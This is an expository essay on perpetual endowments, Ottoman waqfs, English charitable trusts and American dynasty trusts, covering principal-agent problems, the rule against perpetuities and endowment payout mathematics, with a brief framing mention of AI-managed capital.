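# Perpetual endowments, trusts and waqfs run by managers for absent beneficiaries

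## What a perpetual endowment is and who takes part in it

A perpetual endowment is property that an owner sets aside so that its income serves a stated purpose indefinitely. The property, called the corpus, stays intact, and only its earnings go to the purpose. For example, the rent of a farm keeps a school open, or the interest on a fund pays for hospital beds. A manager lets the farm, collects the rent and pays the teacher. The manager may be a trustee, the governing body of a college or, under Islamic law, a *mutawalli*. The people whom the founder wished to help usually take no part in this work. Many are poor, live far apart or do not know that they have a claim, and some are not yet born. They are absent beneficiaries, people with a right to benefit who cannot watch or discipline the manager.

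For more than a thousand years, endowments have paid for mosques, monasteries and colleges and supported rich families. They now come up in debates about artificial intelligence because some participants expect that humans will one day live on income from capital that they legally own but AI systems manage. If the owners could not follow what those systems did, they would be absent beneficiaries.

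### The four main forms

The waqf, the endowment of Islamic law, took shape from about 750 CE, roughly a century after the rise of Islam. *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (Kuran 2001) describes it as a trust that a living man or woman founded to provide a designated service in perpetuity. The founder had to own the property outright, and afterwards nobody could inherit it, mortgage it or, except by special procedures, sell it. *Constructing Ottoman Beneficence* (Singer 2002) explains that the word means "stopping", because dealings in the property stopped. Jurists at first admitted little besides land and buildings, since coins can be spent or stolen, although some Ottoman judges began to accept endowments of cash around the 1400s. Every waqf also had a last beneficiary that could not die out, so if the mosque it supported fell down or the family line ended, the income went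 to the poor.

Scholars divide waqfs into charitable ones, in which the founder kept little or no financial stake, and family ones, which chiefly supported the founder's relatives and descendants. In practice the difference was one of degree. Kuran cites the historian Bahaeddin Yediyıldız's count of eighteenth-century Ottoman foundations, in which 18% were strictly charitable, 7% did nothing for anyone outside the family, and 75% were family waqfs that also gave significant resources to outsiders. These percentages are rough because, as *Keeping while Giving* (Adıgüzel and Kuran 2024) points out, Yediyıldız did not use modern sampling methods. Founders appear less generous in that paper's own sample of 2,394 Istanbul deeds, which leaves out the great foundations of the sultan's circle. They mainly sheltered wealth and paid for prayers for their own souls and those of their kin, and they seldom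 provided for the poor.

The charitable trust belongs to the common law of England and the countries that adopted its legal system. A founder transfers property to trustees, who own it in law but must use it for a purpose that the courts accept as charitable, such as education or the relief of poverty. An ordinary private trust has identifiable beneficiaries who can sue a bad trustee, but a charitable trust has a purpose instead, so a public officer, traditionally the attorney general, enforces it, and it may last for ever. It resembles the waqf closely enough that historians suspect borrowing. Kuran quotes the legal scholar Gaudiosi's judgement that the 1264 statutes of Merton College, Oxford, would pass for a waqf deed if they had been written in Arabic. He finds imitation plausible, though Merton's founder never said where he got the idea.

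In an endowed corporation, such as an incorporated college or a cathedral chapter (the body of clergy who run a cathedral), the property belongs to the corporation, a legal person that outlives its members, rather than to a trustee. The fellows or canons govern the corporation and also live on its income, so managers and beneficiaries are partly the same people. Classical Islamic law had no concept of a corporation, so the manager of a waqf went to court in his own name. According to *The Islamic Waqf's Long Civic Shadow* (Kuran, 2023), the organisations called waqfs in the Middle East today are essentially self-governing charitable corporations, and the older Islamic form is defunct.

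A dynasty trust is a private trust that trustees run for successive generations of the founder's descendants. It is the closest modern counterpart to the family waqf. English judges were discouraging such arrangements in the fourteenth century. Today dynasty trusts are common mainly in American states whose legislatures have abolished or greatly extended the old limit on how long a private trust can last.

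### A soup kitchen in Jerusalem

In May 1552 Hurrem Sultan, known in Europe as Roxelana and the wife of the Ottoman sultan Süleyman I, signed over property to a charitable complex in the old city of Jerusalem. It became known as the Haseki Sultan complex, and Singer has traced its founding through deeds, tax surveys and palace accounts. Hurrem could endow only what she owned, so Süleyman first had to give her the property. He issued ten title deeds in her favour between 1550 and 1557.

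The deed of endowment opens with pages of praise for God, the sultan and Hurrem herself. It then names a supervisor and lists the buildings, the properties that were to pay for them, the staff with their duties and wages, the recipes, the rations and the rules of bookkeeping. The buildings were a mosque, 55 rooms, an inn for travellers with a stable, and a kitchen with its own bakery, granary, woodshed and refectory. To support them, Hurrem gave the revenues of a village near Tripoli, in what is now Lebanon, and property in and around that city: an inn, shops, a covered market, soap factories, eight water mills and three windmills. She also had a double bathhouse built around the corner from the kitchen, to bring in rent.

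The kitchen made rice soup in the morning and cracked-wheat soup in the evening. Hurrem fixed the portions by rank. At each meal an employee received a ladle of soup and two loaves, and a lodger in the rooms received a ladle and one loaf. Four hundred poor people were to have a loaf each and one ladle between two, with a piece of meat to share on Friday evenings. She forbade people to make a habit of carrying food away in copper buckets, and cursed anyone who managed to: "let it give him no sustenance." She was trying to control a kitchen that would soon have to run without her, as she died in 1558.

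The original properties did not last even that long. Tripoli lay some 300 kilometres from Jerusalem, the roads were unsafe, and the revenue collectors needed a military escort. The soap factories constantly needed repairs and their rents were unreliable. By June 1557, when Hurrem's officials drew up a second deed, they had dropped the windmills and two of the factories and added twenty villages in the districts of Jerusalem and Gaza. Once a village was endowed, the dues its peasants had paid as taxes went to the kitchen instead. The kitchen also received the poll tax of 222 Christians in Bethlehem and neighbouring Bayt Jala.

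Kuran's description of the complex, which readers will meet elsewhere, gets the size right but probably combines holdings from different years. It describes a complex founded in 1552 with 26 entire villages, several shops, a covered bazaar, two soap plants, eleven flour mills and two bathhouses, which supported a huge soup kitchen, a mosque and two hostels for pilgrims and wayfarers. Given these dates, the 26 villages cannot all go back to 1552, and the eleven mills look like the eight water mills and three windmills of the first deed.

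Singer regards the endowment as typical of those that the Ottoman dynasty founded, but it was not typical of waqfs in general. Adıgüzel and Kuran estimate that rulers, their families and top officials founded under 3% of all waqfs, and compare the habit of generalising from these to treating Apple and Google as ordinary American firms. The endowment is useful here because so many of its records survive.

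### The players

Kuran counts five groups of players in a waqf: founders, managers, employees, beneficiaries and judges. He adds the state as a sixth, because rulers put pressure on judges and managers.

Founders had mixed motives, from piety to protecting a fortune from confiscation, but all of them wanted the income to go where they had directed it. They could oversee this while they were alive, and many did so by appointing themselves as first manager. Hurrem stipulated that she would share in the administration during her lifetime. After a founder died, their wishes were carried out only to the extent that the deed recorded them and later officials chose to follow it.

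The manager saw more of the endowment's workings than anyone else. He (sometimes she) chose the employees, let the land, ordered repairs and kept the accounts. In a family waqf he normally received 10% to 15% of the income, and he generally had wide authority over the residual, the income left after the expenses the founder had prescribed. In some waqfs the residual was his pay. Even a devout and conscientious manager had good reason to care about the size of his share.

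Employees wanted steady wages and, in Jerusalem, two meals a day. The kitchen there had 37 people on its list in 1552 and 49 by 1557, and each knew part of the business. The pantry keeper knew the stocks, for example, and a revenue collector knew what a particular village had delivered. The manager's job was to put this information together, and employees who owed their jobs to the manager had little reason to do it for anyone else.

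A beneficiary who was served a bowl of soup could tell if it was thin, but not whether the harvest had failed or someone had sold the rice. He could do little about his suspicion, because beneficiaries had no say in evaluating or selecting a waqf's officers (Kuran 2016, *Legal Roots of Authoritarian Rule in the Middle East*). In the Jerusalem case, it is unclear even how a poor person got a place at the kitchen. Singer found detailed records of flour and firewood but almost nothing from the people who ate there.

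A local judge oversaw the manager, settled disputes and had to approve any exchange of property. He was a supervisor, meaning someone who may call the manager to account. He learned about a waqf largely from its deed and from the cases people brought before him, and close supervision was mostly limited to charitable waqfs. Hurrem's kitchen had a second supervisor, the chief white eunuch of the Topkapı Palace in Istanbul. He received regular accounts but was many days' travel away. The endowment paid him no salary, but any surplus was to go to him.

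Rulers both gained and lost from waqfs. A fountain or hospital that a rich subject endowed cost the treasury nothing and reflected well on the sultan, but the endowed property usually became wholly or partly exempt from tax, and many of the officials who should have protected the tax base were founding waqfs themselves. The state's land and tax surveys were broad but often out of date. Hurrem's officials removed Jericho from her list of endowed properties at the last moment in 1557, yet the tax survey of 1560 still showed the village as endowed.

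### The principal-agent problem

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, but has his own aims and knows things the principal does not. Kuran applies the idea to the waqf, with the founder as principal and the manager as the agent who carries out the founder's directives. Shareholders have the same problem with directors, and clients have it with lawyers. But a client can find another lawyer, and a shareholder can read audited accounts, vote against the board or sell his shares. When many shareholders sell, the falling price alerts the others.

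In an endowment these remedies are missing or weak. Suppose a manager can pocket a sum *d*, and would lose *L* (his post, his reputation, the money itself) if somebody found out, which happens with probability *p*. If he cares only about money, stealing pays whenever

*d* > *pL*.

Endowments tend to have a low *p*. The founder is dead and cannot inspect the books or amend the instructions. The beneficiary has no right to see the accounts and no share to sell, so his dissatisfaction cannot affect a market price. He also has little to gain from complaining. If one of the four hundred diners in Jerusalem had uncovered a theft and forced the manager to repay it, he would have received about a four-hundredth of the benefit but borne all the trouble of going to court. And since he could not dismiss the manager, *L* depended on someone else's willingness to act, usually the judge's. The beneficiaries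 could not dismiss the judge either, and Kuran stresses that he was himself an agent bound to carry out the founder's wishes.

Founders knew this, and one response was to leave the manager as little discretion as possible. Kuran calls the resulting rule "static perpetuity", under which the purpose of a waqf and the means of pursuing it stay as the founder fixed them. He argues that founders in a slowly changing economy would have seen rigidity as a small drawback compared with the danger of giving managers sweeping powers. Founders of family waqfs had more reason to hesitate, since they and their relatives would live under the rules, but they too wanted to bind later managers to their own preferences.

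In her account of Jerusalem, Singer argues that departing from a deed is not proof of corruption, as historians have often assumed, because a deed was closer to a general outline than to a blueprint. The managers who exchanged distant soap factories for nearby villages changed the founder's arrangements for the good of the kitchen, and with legal approval. To the people who ate there, a prudent exchange and a crooked one could look much the same for years. This information gap is harmful even when managers are honest, because beneficiaries who cannot tell good management from bad cannot reward the good.

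### How much property was involved

At the end of the eighteenth century, about 20,000 waqfs were operating in the Ottoman empire. Kuran reports an estimate that their combined income equalled a third of the state's total revenue, and infers that they controlled roughly a third of all productive land. This assumes that peasants on waqf land paid at the same rate as peasants on state land whose taxes were farmed out to private collectors. If they paid less, as villagers of some privileged foundations did, the true share of land was higher. Waqfs also drew rent from shops, houses and baths, which would make the share lower. Kuran warns that these estimates rest on debatable assumptions, but says that nobody disputes the orders of magnitude.

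In later work, Adıgüzel and Kuran similarly estimate that waqfs held between a quarter and a third of all real estate in many parts of the region around 1800. They also estimate that Ottoman subjects founded more than 70,000 waqfs over the life of the empire, which is consistent with the figure of 20,000 because many had lapsed and others had not yet been founded.

For particular countries, Kuran's 2001 article gives these shares:

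| Country | Date | Land in waqfs |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria | mid-19th century | half of agricultural land |
| Tunisia | 1883 | a third of agricultural land |
| Egypt | about 1923 | an eighth of cultivated land |
| Iran | about 1923 | a seventh of cultivated land |
| Turkey | 1923 | three-quarters of arable land |

The Turkish figure needs the most caution. It is more than double the regional estimate for 1800, although Ottoman governments spent much of the century in between bringing waqfs under state control. Either the two estimates define waqf land differently or one of them is very inaccurate.

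## How property is set aside for ever

### The founding act

To found a waqf, a property owner declared that he was immobilising the property for ever for a stated purpose. Kuran notes that spoken words could be enough, but most founders wrote the declaration down, using standard formulas supplied by notaries. The founder then appointed the first manager, very often himself for life, and set a rule for choosing later ones. He also stated in the deed which matters, if any, the manager could decide at his own discretion. Finally, he registered the deed with the Islamic court. Adıgüzel and Kuran (2020), in *The Islamic Waqf*, an unfinished early version of their Istanbul study, describe the registered deed as a contract between the founder and society, which the courts were to enforce in perpetuity.

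Only an individual could found a waqf, and until the nineteenth century the founder ordinarily had to be a Muslim. Christians and Jews could set up similar foundations, but without the protection of Islamic law. Once the waqf existed, not even the founder could normally change its purpose. Jurists accepted a brief statement of purpose in the deed, because the poor were the final beneficiaries of every waqf. A brief deed left later managers more to decide for themselves.

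The founder of an English charitable trust signs a deed or makes a will that states the trust's purposes and names the trustees, who then receive the property. The deed usually provides for replacing them, and if it does not, a court can appoint new ones. The courts developed their definition of a charitable purpose from a list in the preamble to a 1601 statute, which includes the relief of the poor and the repair of bridges. The purposes must benefit the public, so a trust that only supports the founder's descendants usually does not qualify.

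Early Muslim jurists regarded providing for one's family as a form of charity, and cited a saying attributed to the Prophet that it is better to leave heirs rich than to leave them begging. A Muslim founder could therefore endow both public and family purposes for ever in one deed. An English founder could endow a public purpose for ever, but for most of English history could not do the same for a family.

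Apart from this, the two procedures are very similar, as Gaudiosi's comparison of the Merton College statutes with a waqf deed suggests, and the English may have copied the Muslims. The trust appeared in Western Europe only in the thirteenth century, some five hundred years after the waqf, and crusaders saw Muslim institutions at first hand between 1095 and 1250. But nobody has produced a document that connects the two, and the similarities may come from shared sources. Kuran thinks that the first founders of waqfs drew on Roman, Persian, Byzantine and Jewish models, and English churchmen knew some of these traditions too. Lawyers in both places also wanted to tie property to a purpose, and could have arrived at similar documents independently.

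### Why a ruler would leave a waqf alone

Landowners in the early Islamic empires had reason to fear their own rulers, who could raise taxes at will or confiscate estates. A ruler's promise to stop was worth little because he could break it. Rulers suffered too, since they could not borrow enough directly from subjects who did not trust them to repay. Both sides needed what economists call a credible commitment, an arrangement that leaves people worse off if they break a promise, and Kuran argues that the waqf provided one.

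His argument starts with a change in who was rich. In seventh-century Arabia most wealth belonged to merchants and herdsmen, who could move or hide it. After the conquests power shifted to Syria and Iraq, where the rich owned land and buildings, which they could not hide. The waqf suited them because jurists treated endowed property as sacred, and a ruler who seized it would look impious. As rulers left waqfs alone, more owners trusted them and endowed property. They then had an interest in spreading sayings of the Prophet in favour of waqfs, which the Qur'an does not mention. The longer the custom lasted, the worse a seizure looked. The officials who might have objected to a permanent loss of tax revenue were landowners themselves.

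Founders provided public services in exchange for this protection. Subjects expected the rich to share their good fortune, and when a wealthy man failed to found a waqf, the sovereign had a widely accepted excuse to confiscate his property. Rulers gave up revenue but were spared the cost of services that people believed the Prophet's own government had provided. Kuran calls this contract implicit because nobody met to negotiate it. It made property safer, but some rulers still seized waqfs, although six Mamluk rulers of Egypt who tried to take major ones before 1517 largely failed because judges resisted.

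A simple inequality shows when the bargain was worth making. Suppose that a ruler seizes private property with probability *q* and waqf property with a smaller probability *r*, and that a founder must spend a share *s* of the waqf's income on outsiders. If he cares only about what his family keeps, he gains from founding a waqf when

(1 − *s*)(1 − *r*) > 1 − *q*.

If *q* were 30% and *r* were 5%, to use invented figures, he could give away up to 26% of the income and still be better off. If *q* were only 8%, he could give away about 3%. Family waqfs should therefore be more common where the rich feel threatened than where they feel safe.

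High officials in seventeenth-century Istanbul and nineteenth-century Egypt were unusually exposed to confiscation and execution, and historians' comparisons suggest that this encouraged them to found family waqfs. In seventeenth-century Bursa, in north-western Turkey, expropriations were rare and officials' estates generally passed to their heirs. Only a small share of the new waqfs there were family waqfs, and only one of those was large. These are only a few cases, though, and the places differed in other ways.

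### What founders wanted

The people closest to the sultan had the most to fear from him. By Yediyıldız's rough count, members of the ruling class founded 80% to 90% of waqfs in eighteenth-century Turkey. Adıgüzel and Kuran later estimated that rulers, their families and top officials founded under 3% of all waqfs, but Yediyıldız's ruling class is a broader category that includes judges, teachers and clerics as well as statesmen and soldiers.

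The same count suggests that most founders gave up some income to protect their wealth, since 93% of the waqfs in it served somebody outside the family. Kuran concludes that the cost of sheltering wealth in a waqf was far from negligible, but the count does not show what share of the income each founder gave up.

The Istanbul deeds, with their shelters for wealth and prayers for the founder's kin, suggest that most founders provided few public services in return for protection. In their draft, Adıgüzel and Kuran find that the highest elites were relatively likely to fund services for the general population, such as hospitals, colleges and large soup kitchens. They also find that women and recent converts to Islam, who faced discrimination in the courts or in working life, were especially likely to use a waqf to shelter wealth. So the idea that founders provided public services in exchange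 for protection fits the great officials well, but ordinary founders gave much less for the protection that officials and jurists had established.

Besides fear of the ruler, inheritance law gave people a reason to found a waqf. The Qur'an reserves two-thirds of an estate for relatives in fixed shares, with a daughter receiving half as much as a son, but the founder of a waqf could name whichever beneficiaries he liked. He could keep an estate in one piece, favour one wife's children or provide for a freed slave, who could not inherit. Local custom strongly influenced these choices. Between 1800 and 1860, 98% of family waqfs in Tripoli, Lebanon, included daughters as beneficiaries, compared with 12% in Nablus, Palestine. Some officials also endowed property they had confiscated, because this made it look legitimate.

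With so many motives involved, it is hard to tell from Ottoman deeds how much fear of expropriation contributed. Its effect is clearer in Indonesia, where the government planned a major land reform in the early 1960s and rural elites moved large amounts of land into waqfs to avoid losing it. In *The Institutional Foundations of Religious Politics*, Bazzi, Koehler-Derrick and Marx (2020) compared regions and found more waqf land, and more mosques and religious schools endowed with it, where the threat was greater. The government later undid the reform, but the waqfs remained, as a 2018 version of the paper notes. The study also links them to stronger electoral support for Islamist parties, local sharia laws and lower farm productivity.

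### English limits

In England the Crown and the great lords resisted perpetual endowment early on. A lord collected dues when a tenant died or left an heir under age, and took the land back if the family died out. A monastery never died or left an heir, so land that passed to one no longer brought the lord this income. Lawyers said such land had gone into *mortmain*, French for "dead hand". In 1279 Edward I's Statute of Mortmain forbade these transfers on pain of forfeiture, although the Crown soon sold licences for exceptions. An act of 1736, aimed at deathbed gifts, made a gift of land to charity void unless the donor signed the deed at least a year before dying. Parliament repealed the mortmain laws in 1960.

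English landowners, like Ottoman ones, wanted to set property aside for ever. From the late thirteenth century to the early sixteenth, they gave land to found chantries, where priests prayed for the founders' souls, in some cases for "as long as the world standeth". *Trading with the Dead*, a study of these contracts, points out that many of them were illegal, so a founder often could not count on the government to enforce them after his death. By contrast, an Ottoman founder who wanted prayers for his soul could expect the courts to support him.

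Judges placed a separate limit on families. A landowner could use a fee tail to fix a line of heirs, none of whom could sell the land, divide it or choose a different successor. *The Invisible Hand from the Grave* (Lam, 2019) recounts that newly rich buyers resented these arrangements when they kept land off the market, then wanted the same for their own families. In the Duke of Norfolk's Case of 1682, the courts settled on a compromise that became the rule against perpetuities. *The Death of the Rule Against Perpetuities* (Dobris, 2000) describes it as a bargain between rich people who wanted to tie up property for ever and heirs who wanted it immediately.

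Under the rule against perpetuities, a future interest in property is valid only if it is certain to vest or fail within 21 years of the death of somebody who was alive when the founder created it. An interest vests when it becomes a particular person's settled entitlement. For example, a man can leave a fund to his son for life and then to the son's children when they reach 21, because every child will either reach that age or die within 21 years of the son's death. But under the traditional rule, a gift to his first grandchild to reach 25 is void from the start, because that grandchild might not be born yet and might turn 25 more than 21 years after everyone now alive has died.

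In practice, the rule against perpetuities allows control for about a century. Out of spite, Wellington Burt, a Michigan railroad magnate, kept his fortune from his family for ninety-one years after he died, until twenty-one years after the death of the last surviving grandchild born in his lifetime.

Charities are largely exempt from the rule, which Dobris attributes to the social good they do. He adds that affection for perpetual charities grew in the twentieth century as mortmain law faded. Hirsch and Wang (1992), in *A Qualitative Theory of the Dead Hand*, criticise the rule for applying one time limit to every kind of control. A founder may want to control how people use a property, how trustees invest it or who receives the income, and these affect society in different ways.

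England still limits private trusts, and since 2010 the usual period for new ones has been a flat 125 years.

### How American states dropped the rule

Many American states went the other way, and *From Here to Eternity* (Waggoner, 2011) traces the change to a federal tax. In 1986 Congress began to tax transfers that skipped a generation, such as a trust for grandchildren, but it exempted a set amount for each donor. It put no time limit on exempt trusts and relied on the states' perpetuity rules to end them. The wealthy had shown little interest in the perpetual trusts that Wisconsin, South Dakota and Idaho already allowed, but after 1986 a longer trust meant more years free of tax.

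A million dollars that grows at 4% a year becomes about 50 million in a century, or about 6.5 million if a 40% tax falls due every twenty-five years. The old rule limited this tax advantage to roughly a hundred years, but in a state without the rule it can continue indefinitely.

Bankers and estate lawyers, who earn fees from trusts, lobbied their legislatures to drop the rule against perpetuities. Delaware did so in 1995 for everything except real estate, and Alaska followed in 1997. By 2000, Dobris counted nine states that had abandoned the rule to some degree. He argues that Alaska's change met no opposition because few Alaskans would ever create a perpetual trust, so voters had no reason to care, and the costs fell on creditors and banks in other states, which had no say in Alaska. The easiest way for those banks to win back business was to ask their own legislatures for the same law.

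The result was the modern dynasty trust. Its founder can decide who counts as a descendant, how much each one receives and what behaviour disqualifies them. Because the beneficiaries do not own the assets, creditors often cannot reach them. In Lam's example, if an heir crashes her car into a city building, the city may have no claim on the trust that supports her. Founders of family waqfs wanted much the same protection, but they were expected by custom to do something for the public in return, which American law does not require of the founder of a dynasty trust.

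It is also unclear who benefits from these trusts in the long run. Waggoner projected how quickly a founder's descendants multiply while their genetic connection to him shrinks. If every descendant has two children, the tenth generation has 1,024 members, all strangers to the founder and each with about a thousandth of his genes. Waggoner considers perpetual trusts a folly and holds Congress mainly responsible.

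### Should the dead have a say?

Joan Weill offered $20 million to rescue Paul Smith's College in New York from insolvency if it added her name to its own. The courts blocked the change because Paul Smith had left the land decades earlier on condition that the college bear his name. Such cases raise the question of how far the living should be bound by a dead owner's wishes.

One argument for letting the dead control property starts from ordinary gifts. An owner may give property away, attach conditions and postpone the date, so a bequest is a gift postponed until after death. Nobody loses by it, because the recipient can refuse. Hirsch and Wang find this natural right to bequeath in Locke and Grotius, although both held that a man's duties to his dependants limited it. Some modern libertarians extend the right to include control without any time limit. The philosopher William Paley accepted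 the right only for things a person had made himself, which excluded land.

Lam thinks that the defence assumes that ownership survives death, which is what it needs to prove. A man who has sold his house cannot give it away, and perhaps death ends his rights in the same way. Nobody thinks that the dead should vote, and Lam says that a business owner cannot leave binding orders about where to build factories. He sees no relevant difference between these powers and control over private wealth. The business example is weaker than the voting one, since Lam himself describes how Milton Hershey put his whole chocolate company under a perpetual trust for an orphan school. A founder who does this cannot dictate every decision, but he can determine who the company is run for.

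Lamb (2014), in *The Power to Bequeath*, agrees that the classic theories of ownership fail to justify bequest, but does not give up on it. He argues that a justification must show that people have interests that a bequest can serve after they die. It seems wrong, for example, to spread lies about a dead woman, burn the manuscript she hoped to publish or break a promise made at her deathbed. Some philosophers explain this by saying that the victim is the person she was while alive. If others undo what she worked for, her life went less well than it might have.

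Lam replies that the intuition fades once we remove everything that concerns the living, such as grieving relatives or the bad character of the liar. He accepts that it is bad in some way for a life's work to come to nothing, but denies that people have a right to be made significant by later generations. He imagines a man whose dying wish is to publish his homeopathic cure for pneumonia. Others publish it out of respect, and hundreds of readers die because they do not seek proper treatment. Lam argues that if we can wrong the dead by making their projects pointless, we can wrong them at least as much by making their projects harmful. The living must therefore judge which projects are good, and once they have judged, the dead man's wish gives them no further reason to carry his project out.

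The example shows that a dead person's wish cannot justify serious harm, but Lam's conclusion is much stronger. Suppose a fund could pay for either of two equally useful clinics, and the donor chose one of them. Most people would think the fund should pay for the one she chose, but Lam has to say that her choice gives it no reason to do so.

Capital Research Center's *What We Owe the Dead* (2018), a reply to an earlier essay by Lam, argues that breaking promises to the dead is wrong in itself and that the living are not wiser just because they came later. Its author works for an organisation that campaigns for donors' wishes. Lam accepts that promises carry some weight, but says that circumstances can override them. He could add that the living don't have to be wiser than a donor to know things the donor could not have known, such as that a disease has disappeared.

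Another argument, made in a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, is that deferring to distant ancestors would be efficient by the usual cost-benefit standard, because people would save more for the future if they could attach conditions. Readers objected that contracts benefit both sides because either side can refuse, which unborn people cannot do. Such a bequest could still benefit them, but the usual reason to expect that it will is missing. The Istanbul deeds support the sceptics, because most founders there used perpetuity mainly to provide for themselves and their families.

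Lam's solution is to let the living decide. But in an endowment that usually means the manager, and the beneficiaries who would gain from a sensible change of purpose cannot watch him make it. A founder's strict instructions may be vain, but they give a judge a standard to hold the manager to.

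## Payout, growth and the odds of lasting

A founder can name the purpose and the manager, but someone still has to decide each year how much to spend. Small differences in spending compound. If two endowments start out equal and earn the same returns, but one spends 2% of its corpus a year and the other 4%, the first will be about seven times as large as the second after a century.

### The yearly equation

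Write *K* for the corpus, *r* for the real return (the return after inflation), *c* for the cost of management and *p* for the payout, the last three as shares of the corpus. Then

next year's *K* = *K* × (1 + *r* − *c* − *p*).

The corpus keeps its purchasing power if the payout rate *p* equals the return after inflation *r* minus the running costs *c*. A fund that earns 6% a year after inflation, costs 1% to run and pays out 5% stays the same size in real terms. If its costs rise to 2% and nothing else changes, it loses 63% of its real value in a century.

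The equation also works for land and buildings, provided that *r* allows for wear. Suppose a waqf lets a soap factory for 6% of its value a year while the building loses 2% a year to decay. The real return is 4%, so a manager who honestly passes on the whole rent is using up the factory, which will lose half its value in 34 years.

When the beneficiaries multiply, the corpus must grow to keep paying each of them the same amount. In Waggoner's example, every descendant has two children, so the family doubles in each generation, or grows by about 2.3% a year if a generation lasts thirty years. A dynasty trust that earns 5% a year after costs can then pay out only about 2.7% if each heir is to receive as much as the founder's children did.

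### Tobin's rule

In 1974 the Yale economist James Tobin called the trustees of a university endowment "the guardians of the future against the claims of the present." Hansmann (1990) quotes the passage at length in *Why Do Universities Have Endowments*. In Tobin's account, the trustees assume that the university is immortal and care as much about students in the distant future as about students today. They therefore seek the highest payout they could sustain forever, which is *r* − *c* in the equation. They ignore expected gifts, so spending rises only after a gift arrives. Hansmann notes that Tobin was interpreting the trustees' outlook and did not clearly endorse it.

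Yale adopted a version of this rule, estimating its long-run real return at 4.5% and setting its payout at the same rate. To smooth its spending, each year it spent 70% of the previous year's amount plus 30% of what the 4.5% rule would give on the endowment's current value. But a fund can shrink badly even when its trustees are careful. According to Hansmann's figures, Yale's endowment lost 46% of its purchasing power between 1969 and 1982, although withdrawals net of new gifts averaged only about 2.4% a year. Returns in those years were poor and inflation was high.

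Uncertain returns also weaken the rule. A fund that loses half its value one year and doubles the next has an average return of 25% but is only back where it started. Haghani and White (2021), in *Spending Like You'll Live Forever*, modelled a portfolio with an average real return of 5.1% and typical endowment volatility. If the trustees spend 5.1% of the fund every year, the average outcome stays level because of a few extremely lucky funds, but in the median case spending falls by about 40% in fifty years and by two-thirds in a hundred. Trustees who want the median to hold steady can spend only the compound return, roughly the average return minus half the variance, or 4.2% here. If they instead promise a fixed $5.10 a year on every $100, the fund has about an even chance of running out within 35 years.

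Campbell and Martin (2025), in *Sustainability in a Risky World*, apply a stricter test, that people should never expect their welfare to decline. The highest payout that passes lies between the riskless return and the fund's expected return, and in the standard model of risky assets it is the midpoint. With Haghani and White's assumptions, including a riskless return of zero, that is about 2.5%.

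Haghani and White go further and ask what payout would be best, using a formula that the economist Robert Merton published in 1969:

best payout = *a* − (*a* − *d*)/*g*.

Here *a* is the certain return that the trustees would accept in place of their risky one, *d* is the rate at which they discount the future, and *g* measures their dislike of risk. The example implies values of about 2.55% for *a* and 2.8 for *g*. If *d* is 2%, the best payout is 2.4%. If the trustees count all generations equally, as Tobin's do, *d* is zero and the best payout is 1.6%. Haghani and White work for an investment firm, and firms that charge a percentage of assets earn more from clients who spend less, but this does not affect the mathematics.

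Trustees who weigh every generation's welfare equally may give later ones much more money. Hansmann objects that this is unfair. Future students will probably be richer than today's, so a university that saves for them transfers money from poorer students to richer ones. It would be fairer, he argues, to borrow and let the richer students repay the debt through higher tuition. He accepts that saving might still do more good in total, because university endowments had earned about 4% a year after inflation over sixty years, while American income per head had grown by about 2%.

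Whether saving does more good than spending today depends on how much less an extra dollar helps people as they get richer. A dollar saved for fifty years at 4% becomes $7.11, while incomes growing at 2% multiply by 2.7. If someone 2.7 times as rich gets 1/2.7 of the benefit from each dollar, saving does about 2.6 times as much good as spending today. If the benefit falls with the square of income, to about 1/7.2, saving does slightly less good.

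Hansmann also thinks trustees should take foreseeable gifts into account and allow for the chance that nobody will want what the university offers. He considers other reasons for holding an endowment, such as insurance against bad years and independence from outsiders. According to HistPhil (2025), a blog on the history of philanthropy, he was sceptical of most of them and found the wish to perpetuate certain values and status the most convincing.

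His argument about fairness holds only if the beneficiaries' own earnings are growing. Students can generally expect that, but a person who lives entirely on an endowment gets richer only if its payments grow.

American law requires private foundations to spend at least 5% of their investment assets a year. In *The Perpetuity Trap*, Ghadamian argues that this minimum has become the norm, and that the duty to preserve the corpus comes before the purpose, even where early spending would do the most good. This is a strong case for higher payouts at a foundation that fights an epidemic, since early spending may prevent most of the cases. It is weaker for an endowment that supports people, because the corpus has to last as long as they do.

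### A share of a growing economy

An endowment can grow in real terms and still become less important, because the economy around it is growing too. If the economy grows at rate *G*, the endowment's share of it changes each year by a factor of (1 + *r* − *c* − *p*)/(1 + *G*). With a real return of 5% after costs and economic growth of 2%, a corpus of 100 develops as follows over a century:

| Payout | Corpus after 100 years | Share of the economy, compared with the start | Yearly spending, first year | Yearly spending after 100 years |
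|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,922 | 2.7 times | 2 | 38 |
| 3% | 724 | unchanged | 3 | 22 |
| 4% | 270 | 37% | 4 | 11 |
| 5% | 100 | 14% | 5 | 5 |

A fund that pays out 4% has nearly tripled its purchasing power, and its trustees could truthfully report that they have more than preserved the capital. But its share of the economy has dropped by almost two-thirds, which matters to anyone who has to buy things that get more expensive as other people get richer, such as housing in a city or a teacher's time. The 2% fund pays its beneficiaries less than the 4% fund does for the first 35 years, and many of them will not live to see its payments overtake the 4% fund's. A fund's share of the economy holds steady when its payout rate equals its return after costs minus the economy's growth rate, which is 3% here.

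A claim fixed in money does much worse than one that rises with prices or with the economy. Take a pension of 100 a year in an economy with 3% inflation and 2% real growth. After a century it buys only what 5 bought at the start, and relative to the economy it is under 1% of its original size. If the pension rises with prices, it still buys what 100 bought at the start, but relative to the economy it has shrunk to 14% of its original size. Only a claim to a fixed share of the economy's income grows with the economy, and after a century it buys what 724 bought at the start.

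A Dutch water bond owned by Yale was still paying interest after 367 years, according to an article listed in gwern.net's *'perpetuities' directory*. But even if inflation had averaged only 1% a year, a fixed payment would by then buy less than 3% of what it first bought. When an endowment owes fixed sums to its beneficiaries while its rents keep up with prices, the purchasing power they lose goes into the residual, the income left after they are paid.

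### Franklin, Holdeen and Burt

If the payout is zero, the equation gives very large sums on paper, and several founders have tried to obtain them. *Ben Franklin's Gift That Keeps On Giving* describes a codicil that Benjamin Franklin added to his will in June 1789, setting up two trusts to last 200 years. Boston and Philadelphia each received £1,000, then about $4,550, to lend to young craftsmen starting in business. The interest would go back into the funds. At 5% a year, £1,000 becomes about £131,000 in a century. Franklin meant each city to spend £100,000 of this on public works and reinvest the other £31,000. His final figure of £4,061,000 per city is that £31,000 multiplied by 131 again.

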